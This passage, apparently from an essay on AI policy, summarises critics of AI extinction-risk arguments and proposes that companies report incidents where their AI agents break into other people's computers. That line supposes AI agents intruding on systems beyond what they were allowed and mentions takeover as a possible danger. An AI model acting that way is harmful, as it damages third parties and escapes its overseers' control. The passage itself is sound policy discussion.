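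Other dissenters can make their case without putting the risk at zero. O'Donovan and colleagues think AI and its researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests, and want policymakers to work on harms that already worry both researchers and the public. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take AI's power seriously but expect institutions to determine how quickly its effects are felt. Van Erven's complaint about distraction could hold even if the risk of extinction were 5%, as long as worrying about extinction did little to reduce it. Some measures would serve both sides. For example, requiring companies to report when their agents break into other people's computers would give the public useful evidence, regardless of whether the worst danger is fraud or a takeover.
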